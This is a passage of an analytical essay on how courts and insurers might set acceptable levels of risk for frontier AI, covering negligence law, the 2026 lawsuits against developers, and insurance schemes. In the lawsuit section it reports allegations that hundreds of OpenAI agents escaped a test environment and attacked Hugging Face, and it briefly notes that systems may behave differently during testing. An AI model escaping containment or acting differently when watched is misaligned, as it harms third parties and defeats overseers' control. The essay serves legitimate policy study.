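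For an AI model, the alternative might be the same model with better safeguards, or a less capable one. Whether software counts as a product remains unsettled in much of the United States, although a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in 2025. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

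Compliance with a safety standard helps a defendant but rarely decides the case. American courts generally treat it as evidence of reasonable care that a jury may find insufficient. Breaking a safety law is often enough to establish a breach of duty, so legal standards work more like a minimum than protection from liability. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, could carry weight in negligence cases in the same way.

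Following a process standard is weaker evidence of reasonable care than meeting a standard that sets a limit. A company can prove that it followed ISO 14971 without showing that the risk criterion it chose was reasonable. When an official document sets a limit, judges may adopt it. In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing* (2011), textile workers sued over hearing loss from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice had set the limit at 90 decibels. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two that ordinary employers could rely on that limit until the law changed at the end of the 1980s, even though noise below it harmed some workers.

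American courts sometimes defer even more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims over a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved its design after a full review. Once a regulator has decided that a device's benefits justify its risks, a jury cannot overrule that decision. Frontier AI has no such approval and no official code with a numerical limit, so judges would have much less to rely on.

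### Juries and explicit risk calculations

Courts that want companies to weigh risks against costs should presumably not punish them for doing so in writing. Many corporate lawyers fear that juries will punish them, and usually cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California motorway and another car struck it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result.

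A Ford memo about fires from leaking fuel made the Pinto notorious. It counted 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each, a total of about $49.5 million. Preventing them would have meant spending $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. Applied to those figures, Hand's formula would not require that spending.

However, as the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the memo was about rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered vehicles from the whole American industry. Ford had written it for the federal traffic safety regulator, using the regulator's value for a life, and the judge in *Grimshaw* kept it out of evidence. The jury did see other documents about the cost of safer fuel tanks, and the appeals court condemned Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against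 corporate profits". The jurors also heard that Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger and that the remedies were cheap, so we can't tell from the verdict alone which of these angered them.

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, nearly all of it punitive, over a fuel-tank fire that burned six people. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer wrote that fatal fires cost the company about $2.40 per car. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

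In an experiment reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 jury-eligible adults different versions of a case in which a carmaker had decided against a safety improvement and people had burned to death. In some versions the company had done no formal analysis. In others it had compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives at stake, using either typical court awards or the traffic safety regulator's higher figure of around $3 million per life. The analysis did not protect the company and tended to increase the punitive damages. Awards were also larger when the company had used the higher value of life, although a company that uses it will spend more on safety. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, meaning that respondents started from the larger number when working out how much would hurt the company.

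The mock jurors read short summaries individually, with no lawyers to defend the calculation and no discussion among themselves. When the US Supreme Court considered punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 2008, it also declined to rely on a group of mock-jury studies that included Viscusi's, because Exxon had partly funded them. Viscusi's experiment is still better evidence than *Grimshaw* that juries punish the calculation itself, and the General Motors verdict also supports this conclusion.

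This is a problem for proposals to make AI developers keep more records. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a careful company's liability, citing research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry. They also want companies to record how they trade off risk against other goals, and why. A record of precautions taken probably does help a defendant, but a record of one rejected because it cost more than the value placed on the expected deaths may do the opposite, even if the reasoning was sound. Legal advice along these lines might help explain why no developer's framework states an acceptable probability of severe harm, though no company has given that reason.

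Hindsight also distorts verdicts. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. They told a second group that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had happened, and asked whether the city had been negligent. In the first group, 24% would have taken the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent. A court may therefore accept less risk after an accident than the same people would have accepted beforehand.

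### The 2026 lawsuits against AI developers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident the previous July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated their actions over about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had deliberately omitted or removed safeguards that it builds into its released models, and had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta says the company has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

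Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and lists precautions that OpenAI failed to take, much as a claimant would in a negligence case. But the legal claims are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and that it is a public nuisance. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. California judges decide whether an interference is unreasonable partly by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social usefulness of the conduct. The court would therefore have to make a comparison similar to Hand's, though not necessarily with numbers.

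Bonta wants the judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also seeks repayment of people's losses and $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the penalties would be only $400,000. It might instead count every misleading statement to a customer. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson on that kind of count in a 2022 case over the marketing of surgical mesh.

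OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It cited the technical and independent reports it had published and its strengthened safeguards. The fact that competitors share the problem would not excuse carelessness under *The T.J. Hooper*, but it could be evidence that no reliable remedy yet exists. There was no report of a ruling by 23 November, when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered Bonta's latest statement on the case.

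Four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the consumer group Public Citizen, had gone further on 12 November by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (Swenson, 2026). In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies themselves assign "intolerably high odds" to catastrophe and have no reliable way to control their systems. Their evidence includes a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

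The defendants' own estimates do not supply the probability that Hand's formula needs. Amodei's figure concerns the future of AI as a whole, so a judge cannot work out from it how much risk one more model from one company adds, or how far a particular safeguard would reduce that risk. The plaintiffs avoid this difficulty by asking for a halt. A judge who granted one would in effect be ruling that no currently achievable level of risk is acceptable.

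The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. California's statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with threats from AI. The state's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

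Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT is closer to ordinary injury law. It includes claims for negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, June 2026). Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if it took reasonable care. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). That month the state also asked for an order barring the development of models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The request was still pending in mid-November.

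All three cases could produce an injunction, a court order that binds the defendant in advance, under penalty of contempt. An injunction would remove the main weakness of negligence law, which is that it acts after the harm. But a judge who ordered OpenAI to contain its agents "adequately" would have to explain what that means, and no published standard contains a figure the judge could use. Litigation may also influence companies before any ruling. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing until it could add safeguards. OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the July attack, so the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

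### Proving that a model caused the harm

Hugging Face could trace its attackers to OpenAI. In many other cases, the link between a model and an injury would be much harder to prove. Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus after asking several AI models for advice. The victims would have to show that a particular model's help made a difference, and its developer could reply that the attackers would have found the same information in another model or a textbook. Courts also sometimes find that a crime by someone else, such as this attack, relieves a defendant of responsibility.

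Statistics may not be enough to prove that AI caused a particular victim's harm. Suppose there would have been ten successful attacks in a decade without AI, and there are fifteen with it. AI caused five of the fifteen, but nobody can tell which five, so the chance that it made the difference for any given victim is one in three. Civil courts normally require a claimant to prove causation as more likely than not, so all the victims could lose, and the developers would pay nothing for the five additional attacks.

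Courts have relaxed this requirement before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share, because the women could not identify which company had made the pills. That worked because the manufacturers all sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ in what they can do and in how well they refuse dangerous requests. The new European directive allows a court to presume causation when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear law, where operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. A similar rule would make it harder for AI developers to escape liability by blaming a thief or a terrorist, but victims would still have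 to connect the attack to a model.

### Harms too large for a court to remedy

A company cannot pay more than it owns, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Economists call a defendant that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million. A precaution that removes the risk for $2 billion a year is worth it for society, but the developer saves money by skipping it, even if it is certain to lose in court after a catastrophe.

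Compulsory liability insurance can make more money available, but only up to the amount that insurers will cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents of November 2026 that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The nuclear industry has a related problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident in the United States at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The arrangement is meant to compensate victims quickly, but the damage could far exceed the cap.

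Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap on damages in return for certified safety practices. The offer could persuade companies to accept outside inspection that they would otherwise resist. It would also reduce the share of a catastrophe's losses that a developer could be liable for, so the certifier would have to require the caution that the threat of damages no longer encouraged. The cap makes sense only if someone other than the court first sets a demanding level of safety.

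A large enough catastrophe might leave no functioning court, or nobody to bring a claim. The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses both this problem and a developer's inability to pay in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents, scaled to the uninsurable risk the developer took, meaning the risk of harms so large that nobody could enforce a compensation award. He would not require proof of malice or recklessness for these damages, and he would apply strict liability to harms from the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI.

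Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in uninsurable harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. The model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw. If the court awards $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's expected punishment is also $100 million. A developer that knew this in advance would have a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the flaw. Weil would make the awards largest for accidents whose prevention would also do the most to prevent the catastrophe.

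If the allegations are true, the July attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind, because the direct damage was limited but the containment failure could have caused much more harm. Under Weil's scheme, the court would try to estimate how much more harm was possible and how likely it was. California's request for $2,500 per violation doesn't require the court to make that estimate.

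Weil's proposal gives developers a reason to care about losses they could never pay for, which ordinary compensation cannot do. Like Hand's formula, however, it requires the court to estimate the probability of harm. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the right award would fall from $10 billion to $100 million, and the court would again have to choose between experts' estimates without an accident record to guide it. A rough estimate might still deter better than ignoring the risk, as courts do now when they award only compensation. But a $10 billion penalty would also give a developer a strong motive to hide its small accidents.

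American constitutional law is another obstacle to Weil's scheme. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be permissible, and an award under the scheme could be thousands of times larger than the compensation. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court allowed juries to consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, but that case involved millions of dollars and a failed attempt to take oil and gas royalties. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it forbade juries to punish a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Even if judges accepted the scheme, it would depend on a court reaching a verdict on a smaller accident before the larger one happened.

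## Insurers: pricing, conditions and refusal of cover

Courts usually judge a precaution after an accident, but an insurer has a reason to examine it beforehand. In return for a premium, the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to a limit, so it loses money if a customer is more dangerous than it thought. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that underwriting standards, the rules by which insurers decide whom to cover and on what terms, often act as guardrails, "setting the threshold for what is considered an acceptable risk". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. Both claims are true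 of only some of the things insurers do.

### Pricing, conditions and refusal

An insurer that only prices a risk sets no upper limit on it. Suppose an insurer estimates that a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $50 million. It expects to pay $500,000 a year on average and might charge $700,000 to cover its expenses and profit as well. If the plant becomes twice as dangerous, the premium might rise to $1.2 million. The owner has a reason to buy any safety device that costs less than it saves in premiums, but can also keep running the more dangerous plant by paying the higher premium.

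An insurer comes closer to setting an acceptable level of risk when it attaches safety conditions to its cover. If it requires sprinklers, it has decided that a plant without them is too dangerous to cover. It bases that decision on the claims it expects and on what its competitors require, and the plant's neighbours have no say. The condition applies before any accident. If the owner ignores it, the insurer may cancel the policy or reject a claim, but it cannot close the plant.

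Refusal of cover can stop an activity that requires insurance. CSIS gives the example of Iran's oil exports. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability insurance for spills and collisions. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, and exports plummeted even though the tankers were no less safe than before. Insurers also turn customers away because they lack the data to set a price, lack the capital to pay a very large claim, or could face too many claims at once. A company that every insurer has rejected may be too dangerous, but the rejections alone do not prove it.

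Insurance can also make people less careful, since somebody else will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counteract it by making customers pay the first part of any loss, adjusting premiums to their records, and monitoring what they do. Insurance makes an activity safer only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness the cover encourages.

### A trillion-dollar loss

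Suppose a frontier developer has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is

$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million per year

A leading developer could afford a premium of that size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. But an insurer that collected $100 million a year would need 10,000 years to save up for the claim, and the catastrophe could happen in the first year, so the insurer would have to hold $1 trillion from the start. Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at $715 billion at the end of 2024. Reinsurers also need that money to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Even if someone could raise the full $1 trillion, investors would expect a return for risking it. A 5% return would cost $50 billion a year, 500 times the expected loss.

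House insurers avoid this problem by pooling risks that are mostly independent. If a company insures a million scattered houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, it can expect about 1,000 fires, and the number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. It therefore needs only a modest reserve for bad years, whereas a company insuring a single trillion-dollar risk has no such average to rely on.

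An insurer could therefore accept the estimate of 1 in 10,000, consider the risk reasonable, and still refuse to cover it because it could not pay the claim. It would have to refuse for the same reason even if the chance were 1 in a million.

If the insurer sold a policy that pays at most $500 million, its expected cost from the catastrophe would be only $50,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the probability would be worth $50 million a year to society but $25,000 to the insurer, which is less than the salary of an inspector to check that the safeguard works. The insurer would therefore have almost no reason to prevent this catastrophe, though partial cover may give it good reasons to prevent smaller accidents.

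### Boiler inspection

Steam boilers are the classic case of insurers making a dangerous technology safer. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The following year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors looked for corroded plates, cracks and faulty safety valves, and set the highest pressure at which the owner could run each boiler. The company typically spent more on inspections than on claims.

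That maximum pressure was a performance limit, as described earlier. The insurer chose the limit, which applied before any explosion, and an owner who exceeded it risked losing cover. The system suited boilers because an inspector could see many of the faults that cause explosions, the damage rarely spread far beyond the site, and there were enough boilers for the insurer to learn which ones failed.

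Inspection by insurers did not protect people from uninsured boilers, and explosions remained common into the twentieth century. One at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts introduced legal rules for boilers two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Many states then wrote the code into law and let insurers' inspectors carry out the compulsory inspections. Explosions became much rarer, but better steel and the new laws arrived in the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed. The history does show that insurers can develop workable safety limits before governments do, and that everybody has to follow those limits only once they become law.

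### Nuclear liability

In the 1950s, American insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover per nuclear reactor, but this was far too little for electricity companies to agree to build. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress added $500 million of public money, which put the original liability cap at $560 million.

The electricity companies have since replaced the government in the second layer of cover. An insurance pool now provides $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. With some 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress has promised to decide what to do.

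The arrangement easily covered the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which the insurers paid about $71 million. At Fukushima, compensation alone has exceeded $70 billion, which is more than the arrangement would have covered. The cap is unrelated to how much damage people near a reactor would accept.

The pool's engineers inspect plants, and premiums depend partly on what they find. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by the operators it insures, and it covers damage to their plants. Operators may have to pay for one another's accidents, so each has an interest in how the others run their plants. The mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the operators set up after Three Mile Island. The institute's inspectors grade each plant, and a good grade lowers the premium.

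The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor and can shut it down. It tightened its own requirements after 1979, so the good safety record since then does not by itself show that regulation by insurance works. Nuclear insurers put extra pressure on companies that already had to meet the government's minimum level of safety.

### Cyber insurance

Insurers began selling cover for computer break-ins in the late 1990s, with low limits and very little data. Over the next two decades, they removed these losses from ordinary business policies and sold separate cyber policies. The market for cyber policies grew to be worth billions of dollars a year.

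Cyber insurance did much less for security than boiler insurance did for boiler safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, which CSIS summarises, that cyber insurers largely failed as regulators. They competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few security measures, and enforced those inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably helped finance the criminals. CSIS accepts this account, but elsewhere in the same report it argues that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Both claims can be true only if those requirements were widespread but weak.

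When ransom claims surged around 2020, many insurers began to require multifactor authentication, a second check on a user's identity besides the password. Checking that customers used it was harder. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services. The manufacturer had stated that it used multifactor authentication, but after an attack Travelers found that it did so only for the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An inspection like those of the boiler insurers might have shown before the attack that the manufacturer was not meeting Travelers' condition.

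Cyber insurers also face criminals who adapt by looking for weaknesses the insurer's questionnaire left out, whereas corrosion doesn't change when inspectors learn to spot it. A flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of policyholders on the same day. AI insurers will have both problems, and may also have to insure systems that behave differently during testing.

### Trout's conditions

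Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) tries to explain why insurance makes some industries safer and not others. If companies were rational, well informed and able to pay for all the harm they cause, liability alone would make them careful enough, and insurance could only make matters worse, through moral hazard. Trout's first condition for insurance to improve safety is therefore that companies take too little care without it. This happens if they cannot pay for the damage, expect a government rescue, underestimate rare disasters, or face competitors who gain by taking less care.

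LawAI, a legal research institute, uses fire insurance as an example. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but the owner gets nothing for protecting them and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covered the whole street would pay for all the fires, so it would have a reason to demand better walls.

The second condition is that the insurer can change what its customers do. According to Trout, this depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Losses that are new, hard to predict or quick to change are more difficult to manage than a steady stream of similar accidents. Trout expects insurance to help least with small risks and with products that harm their own buyers, because buyers already put pressure on the manufacturer. It could help most with catastrophes that harm third parties.

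Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition in Trout's analysis. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research has high upfront costs while rivals share its benefits. A serious accident at one company would also damage the others' reputations, and young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate such accidents. But Trout doubts that the existing insurance market can meet the second condition. The best result would come from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to emerge unless the law requires developers to buy this cover. The law should also bar them from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because no outsider would then lose money by being lenient.

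A single insurer would remove the pressure that weakened cyber insurance, because developers could not move to a competitor with easier conditions. Ownership by the developers would give each of them a stake in the others' safety, as in the nuclear industry. But five or six companies cannot pool risks as a million householders can, and their capital would probably lose value in the same catastrophe. They would also own the body that inspects them. The level of acceptable risk would come from the industry collectively instead of from each company alone, which is an improvement mainly if the developers fear one another's accidents more than they dislike strict conditions. Nuclear operators had a government regulator watching over the whole arrangement. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.)

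### AI exclusions and specialist policies

Most insurers have so far responded to AI by preparing to exclude it. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to remove AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS, which cites the news site The Information. More than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026. The data company Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a claimant merely alleged that it had used AI. Not every insurer with permission to exclude AI will do so. AIG has said it has no current plans to.

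The insurers' explanations suggest ignorance of the risk more than a judgement that AI is too dangerous. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, tested generative AI against nine established criteria for an insurable risk. AI failed three outright, including maximum possible loss and information asymmetry (customers know far more about their own use of AI than insurers can find out). Past losses are a poor guide to price because they vary so widely. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to the most capable ones, and so "price uncertainty rather than risk".

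Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover it, which insurers call silent cover. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover and that nobody had priced it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer might not have to pay for damage caused by an agent. Verisk was drafting exclusions for AI agents before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

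A few specialist insurers do cover AI, on conditions. The German reinsurer Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with each customer and pays if the system does worse, but the customer doesn't have to switch the system off. Armilla AI offers cover up to $25 million per customer for errors such as invented facts. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million and has its own certification standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which combines an independent audit of a company's safeguards with repeated technical tests. Customers have to meet the standard before they get the certificate, much as a boiler owner had to satisfy the inspector. These requirements may well improve customer service agents and similar products, but policies of this size give insurers little reason to study how a frontier model might contribute to a pandemic.

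Frontier developers need much larger amounts of cover. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, although Semafor notes that accounts of the amount differ. Kalinich has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that build frontier models. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

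Anthropic acknowledges the gap in its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. The company warns investors that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also says insurers may lack the expertise to cover a severe incident, in addition to the doubts about the whole industry's capacity that the nonprofits quote in their lawsuit. The prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

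Companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one. Anthropic's warning is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence that insurers cannot currently prevent one by withholding cover, because Anthropic develops and sells its models without full cover anyway.

### Compulsory insurance or licensed verifiers

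Lawmakers could change that by making insurance a condition of developing frontier models. Gabriel Weil, who also proposed the punitive damages described earlier, argues for this as an alternative to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government would license to check developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers. A Connecticut law sets up a trial with up to five verifiers.

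The developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated and so had a reason to rate them generously. A government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only if its officials understood the technology well enough to notice the leniency. Supporters of verifiers often cite UL, the American product-testing company whose mark appears on electrical goods. Weil replies that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who had founded it in 1894 and paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but their customers demand honest results because a faulty product would hurt them. Much of the harm from frontier AI, however, would fall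 on people who never bought it.

Under Weil's proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers can pay. Insurers would evaluate developers, or hire specialists to do it, and provide cover only if developers fix any safety problems found. A major new training run, or a decision to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), would lead to a new evaluation. Weil does not think insurers need to know the exact probability of an accident. They insured the first satellites without any record of losses. They could also charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess, which would reward openness.

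Insurers in this scheme would choose the acceptable level of risk, and a developer that could not get cover would have to stop. This would constrain developers far more than any condition in today's voluntary policies. But how strict insurers would be depends largely on the minimum amount of cover. In the trillion-dollar example, raising the most the insurer could lose from $500 million to $50 billion would raise its expected loss to $5 million a year, still only a twentieth of the expected loss to society. If a government required cover for the full trillion dollars, it would in practice ban frontier development, because nobody could supply that much cover.

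Weil concedes that insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor in the most extreme cases, and recommends separate public oversight for these. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. The proposal's value for catastrophic risk therefore depends on whether the same precautions prevent both small and large harms. Weil thinks they mostly do, and cites the containment failures in the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible for security against theft and for monitoring of agents, but less so for biological weapons, where a developer might avoid almost every ordinary claim and still release a model that helps someone design a virus.

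### A federal backstop

CSIS proposes that the US government pay for part of the largest AI losses. Private insurers would cover losses up to a certain total across the industry. A federal scheme would cover losses above that total once officials had certified a catastrophic AI event. Congress would prepare the scheme now and introduce it in stages. CSIS hopes that insurers will stop excluding AI if they no longer fear thousands of claims from a single faulty model.

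The obvious model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the US government shares insured losses from terrorism up to $100 billion a year. The act restored a market that had collapsed after the attacks of September 2001. But the government has never certified an attack under it, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Deciding whether AI caused a financial crash or a power cut could be much harder than identifying a bombing.

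CSIS itself warns against copying nuclear insurance too closely. Reactors are few, stand in known places and have a single regulator, whereas companies in every industry use the same few AI models, so one defect could cause losses everywhere. This is a good objection to a scheme for all businesses that use AI, but a weaker one to a scheme for the models' developers, because there are far fewer of them than reactors.

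The main objection to a government backstop is that it protects companies from the consequences of the largest accidents, which insurers already have too little reason to prevent. Trout calls this "charity hazard". The government could offset it by charging developers in advance according to their risk, or by making all of them share the cost afterwards, as nuclear operators do. It could also refuse support to developers that fail a safety inspection. Officials would then have to decide what counts as safe enough, so the government would again be setting the level of acceptable risk. CSIS proposes licensing verifiers and developing auditable standards for this purpose, but its main aim is to speed up AI adoption.

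### Catastrophe bonds

Financial markets have more money than insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that developers use catastrophe bonds, which insurers already sell to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the money is in the fund from the start, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

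The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money per year on average and would want four to six times that amount on top, since the risk is so uncertain. The developer would then pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% per year

If five developers each paid $10 million, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Under the proposal, the fund would grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

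To encourage safety, developers would pay more if an independent index rated their precautions poorly. Like an ordinary premium, this would price risk without limiting it, unless regulators also required developers to sell a minimum amount of bonds before operating. The index doesn't yet exist, and whoever designed it would have to decide how much weight to give each precaution.

The most serious practical difficulty is defining the disaster that triggers payment. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed. An AI bond could pay after a court awards damages, which might take years, or when an agent gains access to a certain amount of computing power, which might cause no harm. It could also pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a fixed total, but then a careful developer would bear part of the cost of a careless one. Investors also have reason to hesitate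 because a catastrophe large enough to wipe out the bonds would probably cause AI shares to crash too.

AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators have assumed. That is possible, but investors could also stay away because they could not estimate the risk, distrusted the definition of a disaster or already owned too many technology shares. A regulator could not tell from the unsold bonds alone which of these reasons applied.

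## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

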